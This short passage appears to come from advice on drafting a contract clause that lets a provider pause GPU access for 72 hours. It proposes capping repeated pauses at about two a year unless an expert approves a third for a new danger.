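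Finally, the clause should limit how often the provider can act without an expert's approval. Otherwise, the provider could start a new 72-hour pause as soon as the last one ended and keep the GPUs off for months without having to prove its case. Two pauses a year might be a sensible limit, with a third allowed only if the danger is new and an expert agrees in advance.
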